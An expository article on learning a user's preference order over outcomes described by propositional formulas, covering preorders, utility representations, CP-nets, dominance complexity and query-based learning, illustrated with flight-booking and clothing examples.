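# Preference Elicitation for Decision-Making Agents: Learning a User's Order over Outcomes Described by Formulas

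## What does it mean to learn a user's preference order?

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person prefers by asking them questions. A shopping site, a travel planner or a household robot can choose well for its user only if it has some record of what that user prefers. This record is usually an order over possible outcomes, which ranks some as better than others and some as equally good. An order requires only comparisons, not a measure of how much the user likes each outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could accurately measure the pleasure people get from things, and that social scientists should make do with comparisons.

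A goal alone doesn't tell an agent enough to act well for a user. *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2009) gives the example of a traveller who wants an aisle seat on the morning flight to Athens, but the seat is gone. An agent that has only the goal fails, and the traveller stays at home. A competent assistant would go for the second-best option, but it has to know which option that is. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak also point out that users rarely know what is available, so they tend to name a goal that nothing can satisfy, or one so easy that they end up with less than they could have had.

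### Outcomes and formulas

Suppose the agent books trips that differ only in whether they go by day or by night, whether they are direct or indirect, and whether the seat is in comfort class or economy. The propositional variables *day*, *direct* and *comfort* describe these differences. Each is a statement that is either true or false of a given trip, so if *day* is false, the trip goes by night.

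An outcome is one complete way things can turn out, which here means a value for every variable. For example, "night, direct, economy" is an outcome, but "night, direct" is not, because it leaves the class open. With three yes/no variables there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) uses the same definition of an outcome for attributes with any finite number of values.

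People seldom describe complete outcomes. They ask for "a direct flight, or at least a comfortable seat", which is a formula, a statement built from the variables with "and", "or" and "not". Each outcome makes a formula either true or false, so one can treat a formula as the set of outcomes that make it true. *Day and direct* is a set of two trips, one in each class. *Direct or comfort* is a set of six, everything except the two indirect trips in economy. Formulas with different wording can be the same set, as *not (day or comfort)* and *(not day) and (not comfort)* are. The standard model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) has the same ingredients under other names: a set of possible worlds, a preference relation over them, and a valuation that fixes which variables are true in which world.

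Ranking one formula above another can mean different things. A user who prefers "direct rather than indirect" could be putting every direct trip above every indirect one, or putting each direct trip above only the indirect trip that is otherwise the same. Researchers have several conventions for interpreting such rankings, including the CP-net, a graph with tables of preferences that hold when all else is equal. Each convention produces an order over complete outcomes.

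### The order itself

The basic relation is "at least as good as", written ≽. It is a preorder if it is reflexive, meaning that every trip is at least as good as itself, and transitive, meaning that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A preorder can leave some pairs unranked. If it ranks every pair, it is called total, or complete.

Suppose a user wants to avoid losing sleep and working hours when she travels. On a direct night flight, she sleeps better in comfort class than in economy, and the seat makes no difference to her working day. The comfort trip is therefore at least as good as the economy trip, but not the reverse, so she strictly prefers comfort (written ≻). On a direct day flight, she is awake and cannot work in either class, so each class is at least as good as the other and she is indifferent between them (written ~). If she compares a direct night flight in economy with an indirect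 day flight in economy, she would lose a night's sleep on the first and a full working day on the second. She cannot weigh one loss against the other, so neither trip is at least as good as the other, which makes them incomparable.

*An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (2012) defines both indifference and incomparability this way, but Boutilier and colleagues start from a total preorder, in which every pair of outcomes is comparable.

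Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since "I can't choose" might express either, but transitivity distinguishes them. If the user is indifferent between two trips, she must prefer an improved version of one to the other, because A′ ≻ A and A ~ B imply A′ ≻ B. If the night flight is upgraded from economy to comfort class, which she likes better, she may still be unable to rank it against the indirect day flight, in which case she was not indifferent between the original trips. A single "no" can therefore be ambiguous to the agent. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) warn in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* that if a user does not prefer the first outcome to the second, it does not follow that she prefers the second, because the two may be incomparable. An agent that needs to know which relation holds has to ask both whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at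 least as good as A.

Transitivity is an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. No preorder fits these judgements. Most methods for learning preferences still assume transitivity, which lets the agent infer many comparisons without asking about them.

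### When one number per outcome is enough

A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. With finitely many outcomes, every total preorder has one, which we can construct by giving each outcome the number of outcomes it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no lower. If A ≻ B, A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so it is strictly higher. Some total preorders on infinite sets have no utility function, and Gerard Debreu described one in 1954. The numbers represent only the order, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, and a gap of 10 between two trips does not mean that one is much better.

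An incomplete preorder has no such function. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so any function that assigns numbers to two incomparable trips ranks them, even though the user did not.

Using several functions at once does work. For the traveller above, two are enough, one for sleep and one for working time. The scores below are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

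| Trip | Sleep | Working time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, direct, comfort | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Night, direct, economy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Day, direct, either class | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Day, indirect, economy | 3 | 1 | 4 |

We can reproduce every judgement the user made by counting one trip as at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high in both the sleep and the working-time columns. The sum of the two scores is higher for the better trip wherever she has a strict preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incomplete orders can have a one-way representation of this kind. But we can't infer her preferences from the sum alone. It puts the comfort night flight above the indirect day flight, 5 to 4, though she cannot rank them, and it wrongly implies that the economy night flight and the indirect day flight are equally good to her.

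A family of functions that must all agree is called a multi-utility representation. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) draws the same contrast between one function, which loses information about an incomplete preorder, and a family, which need not. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024) report in *Partial representations of orderings* that every preorder has such a family. To build one, define for each outcome Z a function that is 1 for the outcomes at least as good as Z and 0 for the rest. If A ≽ B, transitivity guarantees that A scores 1 wherever B does. Conversely, suppose A scores at least as high as B on every function. B scores 1 on its own function by reflexivity, so A must too, which means A ≽ B. This construction uses as many functions as there are outcomes. The traveller's order is unusually simple, because two considerations account for everything she cares about.

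### Why the agent cannot ask for the whole ranking

Three attributes give eight outcomes, few enough that the user could more or less write the order down. The outcomes form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, but she doesn't have to compare them all, because some preferences follow from others by transitivity. If she ranks every pair strictly, there are 8! = 40,320 possible rankings. If each question has the form "A or B?", k answers can distinguish at most 2^k rankings. Since 2^15 is only 32,768, no method can guarantee the full ranking with fewer than 16 questions. For N outcomes, the same argument gives a lower bound of log₂(N!) questions.

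| Yes/no attributes | Outcomes | Pairs | Fewest comparisons that can guarantee a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 8,770 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | about 19.5 million |

Twenty attributes is not many for a flight, a car or a camera. A user who answered one question every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than six years to answer 19.5 million questions. Storage is also a problem. Endriss (2011) notes in *Preference Representation* that a table of utilities grows in proportion to the number of outcomes and an explicit list of ranked pairs grows with the square of that number, so both work well only when there are few outcomes.

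Incomparability makes the worst case much worse. If the user can't rank any two outcomes, transitivity doesn't help, because the answer about one pair implies nothing about any other. An agent limited to comparing outcomes would have to ask about all 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs to be sure of the user's order.

Real catalogues contain far fewer items than the attributes allow, but ranking them all is still a lot of work. Brafman and Domshlak counted 2,707 digital cameras on one shopping site in May 2007, and the same formula gives about 27,000 comparisons for a full ranking. The individual comparisons are also hard. Their example is a choice between a four-star hotel in Cuba, near the beach with a health club and breakfast, and a five-star hotel in the centre of Barcelona with four swimming pools. Most people would have to think about that for a while, and few would want to do it again with another pair.

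Two facts make the task feasible, and most work on elicitation tries to exploit one or the other. First, the agent often does not need the whole order. If it knows which of five objects the user likes best, it does not need to rank the other four. Second, preferences tend to have regularities. If the user prefers direct to indirect trips whenever everything else is equal, then with twenty attributes that one statement determines which trip she prefers in 524,288 pairs.

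### Acting over time

Boutilier and colleagues consider only decisions like booking a trip from a list, where the agent makes a single choice with a known result. An order over outcomes is enough for such a decision, because the agent can pick the available action with the best outcome. Many agents instead act step by step without knowing what will happen. A booking agent might wait for a better seat and lose the one it could have had. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (which seats are left, how many days remain), a set of actions (book, wait), and the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. There is usually also a numerical reward for each step. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation,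 for instance "wait until three days before departure, then book the best seat left". The standard aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, which requires more than an order. For example, whether to accept an even chance of losing the direct flight depends on how much better that flight is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive numbers that measure such differences from a person's preferences between lotteries.

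### Asking and watching

An agent can also learn preferences without asking anything, from data such as past bookings or a shop's sales records. This is passive learning because the agent doesn't choose the data, whereas in elicitation it learns actively by picking the questions. Koriche and Zanuttini imagine a domestic robot that does both. It looks at the earlier flight reservations of its owner, a scientist called Susan, and then asks her a few questions.

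The difference matters because records cover only the choices the user happened to face. Suppose every direct flight on offer so far left during the day, every indirect one left at night, and the user always took the direct one. She may prefer direct flights or she may prefer day travel, and more bookings of the same kind will not show which. An active learner can ask her to compare a direct and an indirect flight that both leave at night. But answering questions takes patience, and Brafman and Domshlak observe that ordinary online shoppers are reluctant to give much of it.

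If the agent acts on a mistaken preference order, it may book a flight the user doesn't want, and she may not find out until she is at the airport. Getting the order right matters more as the agent does more without checking with her. This is one reason AI alignment researchers are interested in value learning, where a system learns what people want instead of having it written in by hand.

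## How do statements about formulas become an order over outcomes?

A booking agent has to turn a statement like "I prefer direct flights to indirect ones" into comparisons between whole trips. Four of the eight trips are direct and four are indirect, so the statement could rank as many as sixteen pairs.

### What "I prefer A to B" can mean

Some statements compare formulas that can be true together. If someone prefers a direct flight to a comfortable seat, a direct flight in comfort class satisfies both formulas, but the person doesn't think it is better than itself. Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded the logic of preference in 1957 and 1963, avoided this problem by comparing "A and not B" with "B and not A". In this example, they would compare direct trips in economy with indirect trips in comfort class. Patel (2016), in *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems*,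 does the same and then defines five readings of the comparison.

The strictest reading puts every A-outcome above every B-outcome, which ranks all sixteen pairs. A more lenient one requires only that the best A-outcome beat the best B-outcome, so the statement can hold even if a few direct flights are bad. Another requires the worst A-outcome to beat the worst B-outcome, and a very weak one requires only that some A-outcome beat some B-outcome.

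Von Wright's own reading is ceteris paribus, "all else being equal". Each direct trip ranks above the indirect trip at the same time of day and in the same class, so this orders only four pairs. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whoever prefers A to B must also prefer "A and R" to "B and R", and "A and not R" to "B and not R", for every variable R that the statement leaves out. Hansson (2009) writes in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* that when he told his wife a round table was better than a square one, he meant a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price.

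The readings come apart as soon as the user makes two statements. Suppose she prefers day to night and direct to indirect.

| Reading | Order over the eight trips |
|---|---|
| Every A beats every B | None, because indirect day trips and direct night trips would each have to beat the other |
| Best A beats best B | The two direct day trips on top, the other six tied below |
| Worst A beats worst B | The two indirect night trips at the bottom, the other six tied above |
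| Ceteris paribus | Within each class, direct day on top and indirect night at the bottom, the other two unranked; 10 of 28 pairs in all |

Many orders fit the statements under either the best-against-best or the worst-against-worst reading. The table shows the orders that Patel's algorithms pick. These place every trip as high as the statements allow under the first reading and as low as they allow under the second.

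Comparing only the best trips allows exceptions. A user might prefer day to night in general, but night to day if the trip is indirect. These statements contradict each other when read ceteris paribus, because they rank the same indirect trips in opposite ways. Both can hold if only the best trips are compared and the user ranks direct day trips first, then all night trips, then indirect day trips. An agent that reads statements ceteris paribus has to let the more specific statement override the general one.

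Brafman and Domshlak consider ceteris paribus the most widely accepted reading, because it assumes so little that it rarely leads to unwarranted conclusions. Patel asked 56 people what they wanted in a laptop, and their answers contained 535 expressions of preference. About 51% were worded in a way that fits either the every-against-every reading or ceteris paribus, and 14% in a way that fits a comparison of the best or the worst outcomes. Most of the rest were numbers, such as a budget. But Patel went by wording alone and didn't ask follow-up questions, so we can't tell how many of the 51% meant "all else being equal".

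### Adding up weights

Suppose another traveller prefers day trips to night trips and direct trips to indirect ones. She also prefers economy by day and comfort class by night. This gives her three goals: *day*, *direct*, and "right class", defined as *(day and economy) or (night and comfort)*.

One way to use these goals to order trips is to give each formula a weight and score each trip by adding the weights of the formulas that are true of it. Another is to rank the goals by priority. The table shows both, with invented weights of 3 for *day* and 2 for each of the others.

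| Trip | Goals met | Score | Place by priority: day, direct, right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, direct, economy | all three | 7 | 1 |
| Day, direct, comfort | day, direct | 5 | 2 |
| Day, indirect, economy | day, right class | 5 | 3 |
| Day, indirect, comfort | day | 3 | 4 |
| Night, direct, comfort | direct, right class | 4 | 5 |
| Night, direct, economy | direct | 2 | 6 |
| Night, indirect, comfort | right class | 2 | 7 |
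| Night, indirect, economy | none | 0 | 8 |

Penalizing unmet goals works just as well as awarding points for met ones. Logicians also use penalties for rules that allow exceptions. *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics* (2025) describes ranking functions that add a fixed penalty each time a situation violates such a rule.

Generalised additive utilities achieve the same thing with tables. A utility function is additive if it is a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute. With n yes/no attributes, it takes 2n numbers instead of the 2^n in a full table. But then the user's preference about one attribute can't depend on another. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, a user with an additive utility function who likes milk in coffee must also like it in tea. Our traveller has no additive utility function, because economy would have to score higher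 than comfort by day and lower by night.

A generalised additive function is a sum in which each part can depend on several attributes, and the parts may share attributes. The traveller's score in the table above is the sum of two parts. One depends on time and class, and gives 5 points for day economy, 3 for day comfort, 2 for night comfort and 0 for night economy. The other gives 2 points for a direct flight. Generalised additive functions and weighted formulas can express exactly the same orders, because a weighted formula is a function of the attributes it mentions, and we can write any table as a set of weighted formulas, one for each row.

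Weighted formulas can represent any total preorder over finitely many outcomes, if necessary by giving each outcome its own formula. Using formulas or utility tables saves effort only when they are small. Neither language can leave two outcomes incomparable, because each defines a single utility function. Both also require numbers, which Brafman and Domshlak doubt casual shoppers will provide, since people say that they like vanilla without saying how many dollars it is worth to them.

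### Putting goals in order of priority

A priority list can order outcomes without numbers. To compare two outcomes, the agent goes down the list to the first goal that only one of them meets, and ranks that outcome higher. This is called a lexicographic comparison because dictionaries order words the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alice judges houses by cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. If two houses are both cheap and neither is of high quality, she chooses between them by neighbourhood.

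In a priority list, lower goals can never combine to outweigh a higher one. An indirect day trip in comfort class meets only the goal *day*, and a direct night trip in comfort class meets the other two. The priority list ranks the day trip higher, but the weights put the night trip ahead, 4 to 3. Weights can reproduce the order of any priority list, as 4, 2 and 1 would here, but each weight must exceed the sum of the weights below it. If the weights kept doubling in this way, the top weight for twenty goals would be 524,288.

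*Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization* (Gimenez and Mengin, 2023) describes a more flexible version called a lexicographic preference tree, in which the order of importance can vary. For example, stops might matter more than class by day and less by night. The result is still a lexicographic total order.

### CP-nets

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a compact record of ceteris paribus preferences. To build one, the agent asks the user which other attributes affect her preference over each attribute, such as class. These are the attribute's parents. For each combination of the parents' values, she ranks the attribute's values, all else being equal, and the agent records the ranking as a row in a conditional preference table. The agent can also learn the tables from comparisons between outcomes. An arrow runs from each parent to the attributes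 that depend on it. Our traveller's net has one arrow, from time to class.

| Attribute | Parents | Preference, all else being equal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | none | day ≻ night |
| Stops | none | direct ≻ indirect |
| Class | time | by day: economy ≻ comfort |
| | | by night: comfort ≻ economy |

The arrow means only that the preference about one attribute depends on another attribute, not that flying by night causes anything. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) distinguishes graphs of this kind from causal ones.

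A CP-net with twenty yes/no attributes, each with at most three parents, has at most 20 × 8 = 160 rows, while there are over a million outcomes. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) allow any propositional formula as the condition of a row, which can make the tables exponentially smaller. However, each row still ranks only the values of a single attribute.

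Under the ceteris paribus reading, each row ranks swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in exactly one attribute. The eight trips form twelve swaps, four for each attribute, and the net ranks all of them. An improving flip changes one attribute to a better value, according to the row that applies. One outcome dominates another if a sequence of improving flips leads from the second to the first. For example, a traveller with an indirect night trip in economy can upgrade to comfort, move to the day, and then go back to economy. Each step is an improvement, and class changes twice because the better class depends on the time.

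Boutilier and colleagues proved that in a net without cycles, A dominates B exactly when A is above B in every total order that satisfies the tables. If neither dominates the other, some of those orders put A above B and others put B above A, and the net leaves the two incomparable. The user may be unable to rank them, or the agent may not have asked, and the net doesn't show which.

### The order on the eight trips

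Leaving stops aside, the tables put the four combinations of time and class in a single line:

day economy ≻ day comfort ≻ night comfort ≻ night economy

The class table gives the two outer steps. The middle step follows from preferring day to night, as both trips are in comfort class. This is a little surprising, because the traveller never said that time matters more than class, yet the day trip in the wrong class ranks above the night trip in the right one. Boutilier and colleagues noticed the same effect in a net for soup and wine. Under the ceteris paribus reading, violating the preference for a parent is worse than violating the preference for its child. The net may still not determine whether two violations further down are worse than one at the top.

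When we add stops, which have no parents and no children, every improving flip either moves a trip up the line or makes an indirect trip direct, and leaves the other feature unchanged. So one trip dominates another exactly when it is at least as high on the line and at least as good on stops, and better on at least one of the two. Two trips are incomparable when the higher one is indirect and the lower one is direct. Each choice of two places on the line gives one such pair, for a total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. The net ranks the other 22 of the 28 pairs, twelve by a single flip and ten by transitivity.

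Fourteen of the 40,320 possible strict rankings satisfy this net. In each, the four direct trips follow the order of the line, as do the four indirect ones, and every direct trip comes before its indirect twin. Goldsmith and colleagues note that every preference order fits some CP-net if cycles are allowed, but users with different orders can share a net, as in this example.

### Why acyclic nets are consistent

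A set of preferences is consistent if it doesn't imply that any outcome is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic net is consistent by constructing an order that satisfies it. The construction starts with an attribute that has no parents, such as time, and puts every day trip above every night trip. Within each group, it repeats this step with another attribute whose parents already have values. Taking stops next and class last produces the same order as the priority list above. Because the net has no cycles, such an attribute is always available until every attribute has a value.

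When dependencies form a cycle, whether the preferences are consistent depends on the tables. Suppose the traveller's preferred time also depended on class, so that she preferred night in economy and day in comfort. Then day comfort improves to day economy, to night economy, to night comfort, and back to day comfort, so every trip in the loop is better than itself. Goldsmith and colleagues give an example of a cycle with consistent preferences. A diner wants red wine with meat and white with fish, and likewise meat with red and fish with white. Wine and food depend on each other, and there are two best meals. No acyclic net can express these preferences.

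Indifference can cause trouble even without a cycle in the graph. If the traveller were indifferent between day and night, all else being equal, but kept her preferences about class, we would get

day economy ≻ day comfort ~ night comfort ≻ night economy ~ day economy

and day economy would be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that someone with such conditional preferences cannot be indifferent to the parent attribute, ceteris paribus. A user who only wants the class to suit the time needs a cyclic net, or a single attribute that combines the two.

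### Finding the best outcome in one sweep

An acyclic net has a unique best outcome, as long as no table contains ties. To find it, the agent goes through the attributes, parents before children, and gives each its best value under the values already chosen. For the trips, that means day, then direct, then economy. The same steps applied to any other trip never make it worse and always end at day, direct, economy, so this trip dominates all the others. The search takes time proportional to the number of attributes.

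The sweep also works when some values are fixed. If the traveller has to fly at night, the sweep gives night, direct, comfort. Boutilier and colleagues describe a viewer for medical records that works this way. When a doctor opens one part of a scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and rearranges the other images and notes to suit it. Gimenez and Mengin show that the sweep extends to some cyclic nets, in which the cycle disappears as attributes receive values.

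### Comparing two arbitrary outcomes

The sweep doesn't help if only two flights are left and they differ in several attributes. The agent then has to find a sequence of improving flips from one to the other or establish that there is none, and a wrong flip can be impossible to undo. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, with a red shirt if the two match and a white shirt if they don't. This person prefers a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt to a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt. To show this, the agent starts from the second outfit and changes the jacket to black, then the shirt to white because the jacket and trousers no longer match. Changing the trousers to black first is also an improvement, but the agent then can't reach the first outfit, since black trousers can never improve to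 white.

Even if the attributes form a simple chain, the length of the shortest sequence can grow with the square of the number of attributes. If attributes can have any number of parents, the length can grow exponentially. The task is a form of planning in which each row of a table is an action that requires the parents to have certain values. Its difficulty depends on the graph, as these results for yes/no attributes show.

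| Graph | Worst-case difficulty of testing dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree, with at most one parent for each attribute | Quadratic time in Boutilier and colleagues' algorithm |
| No loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | Polynomial time, if the number of parents is bounded |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete: as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly |
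| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete: as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes |

*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) reports a linear-time method for trees. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) shows that the problem is NP-hard even when no attribute has more than three parents, and lists as an open question whether it is in NP for every acyclic net. Many cases are easier than the worst case. The algorithm in *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) splits a query into queries about smaller nets, and can sometimes return "no" after a single check.

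An agent that only has to show the user a sensible list can avoid the problem. Boutilier and colleagues prove that it can sort m outcomes in time proportional to n × m², where n is the number of attributes, without placing any outcome above one that dominates it. For each pair, the agent only checks whether some order that satisfies the net would put one outcome above the other. The relative position of incomparable trips on the list therefore doesn't show which is better.

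### How much is a direct flight worth?

Ceteris paribus statements don't express how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that a user who prefers *a* to *not a* and *b* to *not b* has not told the agent which to give up when she can't have both. All six pairs that the trip net does not order involve such a trade-off, since the traveller must accept a worse time or class to get a direct flight. The last column measures that loss with the scores used earlier for time and class.

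| Indirect trip | Direct trip | Points lost on time and class by flying direct |
|---|---|---|
| Day, economy | Day, comfort | 2 |
| Day, economy | Night, comfort | 3 |
| Day, economy | Night, economy | 5 |
| Day, comfort | Night, comfort | 1 |
| Day, comfort | Night, economy | 3 |
| Night, comfort | Night, economy | 2 |

One remedy is to let the user say which attributes are more important. Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012), in *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences*, use TCP-nets, an extension of CP-nets that includes such statements. "Time is more important than stops" means that if two trips differ only in time and stops, the user prefers the one at the better time. If our traveller adds that stops are more important than class, the two statements and transitivity settle all six pairs, and the result is again the priority order.

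Importance can be conditional, too. In the paper's example, a traveller on a KLM day flight cares more about a stopover in Amsterdam, where he likes the airport casino, than about business class. On British Airways, he cares more about business class. But these statements still don't contain amounts, so if a user calls price more important than stops, the agent will add a stop to save her one euro.

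Utility functions can express how much better one outcome is than another. Brafman and colleagues prove that for every acyclic CP-net there is a generalised additive utility function that respects it, with one term for each attribute and its parents. The agent can find such a function by solving linear inequalities that require every improving flip to raise the score. In the trip example, once we fix the scores for time and class, only the value of a direct flight is left to choose. If that value is above 5 points, the direct trip wins all six comparisons, and if it is below 1 point, the direct trip loses them all. At 2 points, it wins one, ties two and loses three.

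But the net is compatible with any positive value, so a function the agent picks this way ranks the six pairs without any evidence about what the traveller wants. Brafman and colleagues use such a function only as a first guess. Their system shows the user the highest-scoring flights, and she either accepts one or marks the best of them. Her choice adds inequalities, and the system computes a new function and list. In tests of a flight-booking prototype, this typically found the best flight within very few rounds. The user never has to state a number, but she must make some trade-offs herself, and the method relies on her making them consistently.

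## How many questions does it take to learn the whole order?

The agent could fill in the trip net's four rows with four questions if it already knew that the traveller's preferred class depends on the time of day and that there are no other dependencies. Usually the agent doesn't know which attributes depend on which, and the user may never have thought about it, so the agent has to find the arrows as well as the rows. Some recommender systems describe products with thousands of attributes, but Koriche and Zanuttini expect only a small fraction of these to matter to any one user.

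### What the agent can ask

Most results on this problem use a model called exact learning with queries, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. The agent must learn the user's order exactly, and its performance is measured by the number of questions it needs in the worst case. Angluin's model has membership and equivalence queries, while value and demand queries come from research on auctions and shopping agents.

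| Type | Example | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership query | "Do you prefer the direct night flight in comfort class to the same flight in economy?" | Yes or no, for one pair of outcomes |
| Equivalence query | "Here is my whole model of your preferences. Is it right?" | "Yes", or one pair that the model gets wrong |
| Value query | "How much are this flight and this hotel worth to you together?" | A number for one outcome |
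| Demand query | "At these prices, which combination would you buy?" | The best choice at those prices |

A user could hardly answer an equivalence query, because she would have to read a CP-net and check it against all her preferences. But an agent can get the same information by acting on its model and watching how she responds. If a robot lays out the clothes it thinks its owner would like best and she changes the shirt, her correction is a counterexample. An agent with a file of past choices can also search it for one that contradicts its model. Koriche and Zanuttini note that an agent learning this way never makes more mistakes than the worst-case number of equivalence queries, so an upper limit on the queries also applies to the mistakes.

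Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, doubt that watching a customer can replace equivalence queries for real products. A shopping system predicts the best product, whereas an equivalence query tests the predicted preference between every pair of products. A customer who is happy with the recommendation won't correct a mistake in the order of two products further down the list. Watching can therefore replace equivalence queries only for the part of the order that the agent acts on.

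In an auction, demand queries can fill this role. According to Alanazi and colleagues, *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) showed how to convert any exact learning method based on membership and equivalence queries into one that uses value and demand queries.

### Why the questions are about swaps

Most of the methods below ask only about swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in a single attribute. The marketing researchers Paul Green and V. Srinivasan observed in 1978 that people can compare options meaningfully if the options differ in very few attributes. In an example from Alanazi and colleagues, two laptops each have a nice feature that the other lacks. Most people would find it easier to compare two laptops that differ in only one feature.

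Swaps are also easier for the agent to predict. With an acyclic net, it can predict the user's answer about a swap by looking up one row, while predicting her answer about an arbitrary pair can be NP-hard. The agent loses no information about the net by asking only about swaps. The rest of the net's order follows from them, so if the agent's net is wrong about any pair, it is also wrong about some swap.

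Real choices are often between outcomes that differ in many ways, and results about swaps don't cover an agent that has to learn from such choices. An agent that could ask about any pair of outcomes might also need fewer questions than one limited to swaps.

### Learning what Susan likes to wear

Koriche and Zanuttini demonstrate their algorithm on the jacket, trousers and shirt from the earlier example. As before, the scientist, whom they call Susan, prefers a black jacket, black trousers, and a red shirt only if the jacket and trousers match. Her wardrobe also has two coats, two hats and two pairs of shoes. She has no preferences about these, but her robot doesn't know that.

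Susan always comes home late before evening ceremonies, so the robot chooses her outfit from whatever is clean. If she doesn't like it, she has time to swap only one item, and the robot observes that swap. The next morning, it may ask her a few questions.

The robot starts with an empty net. When Susan makes a change that no row explains, the robot adds a row that ranks the two values as she did and stores with it the outfit she wore. If an existing row ranks the two values the other way, that row must lack a parent, and the robot has to find the missing parent. It also looks for a missing parent if its net ranks two outfits that Susan doesn't rank.

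Suppose the robot has learned that Susan prefers the black jacket. One evening the white trousers are in the wash, and the robot lays out the black jacket, the black trousers and the white shirt. Susan changes to the red shirt, so the robot adds the row "red ≻ white". Before the next ceremony, the black trousers are in the wash. The robot lays out the black jacket, the white trousers and the red shirt, and Susan changes to the white shirt.

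The robot now has one outfit with which Susan prefers a red shirt and another with which she doesn't, so some difference between the outfits must be responsible. To find it, the robot puts the items in a fixed order: coat, hat, jacket, trousers, shirt, shoes. It then asks whether she would prefer a red shirt to a white one with the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and everything else from the second. She says no. The robot now takes the trousers from the first evening as well and asks again, and she says yes. Only the trousers changed between the two questions, so they are a parent of the shirt. The robot replaces its row with two, red with black trousers and white with white trousers.

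This search always finds a parent, because if the robot turned one outfit into the other item by item, Susan's answer would have to change at some step, and the item replaced at that step is a parent. The robot starts in the middle and halves the range each time, so it finds such a step among n attributes with at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Koriche and Zanuttini stop the example here, but the net is still incomplete. The table continues it with the same algorithm.

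| Robot lays out (jacket, trousers, shirt) | Susan changes | Robot learns | Questions next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, black, white | Shirt to red | A first row for shirts | 0 |
| Black, white, red | Shirt to white | Trousers are a parent of the shirt | 2 |
| Black, white, white | Trousers to black | The row for trousers | 0 |
| White, black, red | Shirt to white | The jacket is also a parent | 3 |
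| White, white, white | Shirt to red | The last row for shirts | 0 |

Susan corrects the robot six times, including the correction that taught it about jackets, and answers five questions. On the last evening the robot has no row for a white jacket with white trousers, so it guesses. If it had picked the red shirt, Susan would have left the outfit alone and the row would still be missing.

### How the number of questions grows

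Koriche and Zanuttini define the size of a net, |N|, as its number of rows plus its number of arrows. They prove that the algorithm adds only rows and arrows that belong to the user's net. Each counterexample therefore brings the agent's net at least one row or arrow closer to the user's, so the agent needs at most |N| + 1 equivalence queries, including the last one, which confirms the result. Each search finds a new arrow, so a net with e arrows takes at most e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries.

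| Net | Attributes | Rows | Arrows | Equivalence queries, at most | Membership queries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Susan's clothes | 6 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Susan's clothes, with 994 more irrelevant attributes | 1,000 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Largest acyclic net with at most three parents per attribute | 20 | 143 | 54 | 198 | 270 |

The bound barely changes if Susan's robot has to consider a thousand attributes instead of six. Learning theorists call an algorithm attribute-efficient if the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of what it learns, but only logarithmically with the number of attributes. For twenty attributes, the two bounds add up to 468 queries, while a full ranking could take 19.5 million comparisons. This saving depends entirely on whether a small net can describe the user's preferences.

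If each attribute has at most one parent, the user's corrections don't have to be swaps. In another of Koriche and Zanuttini's examples, Susan passes over the first flight on the robot's list and books the second, which differs in both class and time of day. After that one choice, the robot asks seven questions about class and seven about time. It learns that her preferred class depends on whether she flies by day or night, and that her preferred time of day depends on how long before the conference she leaves.

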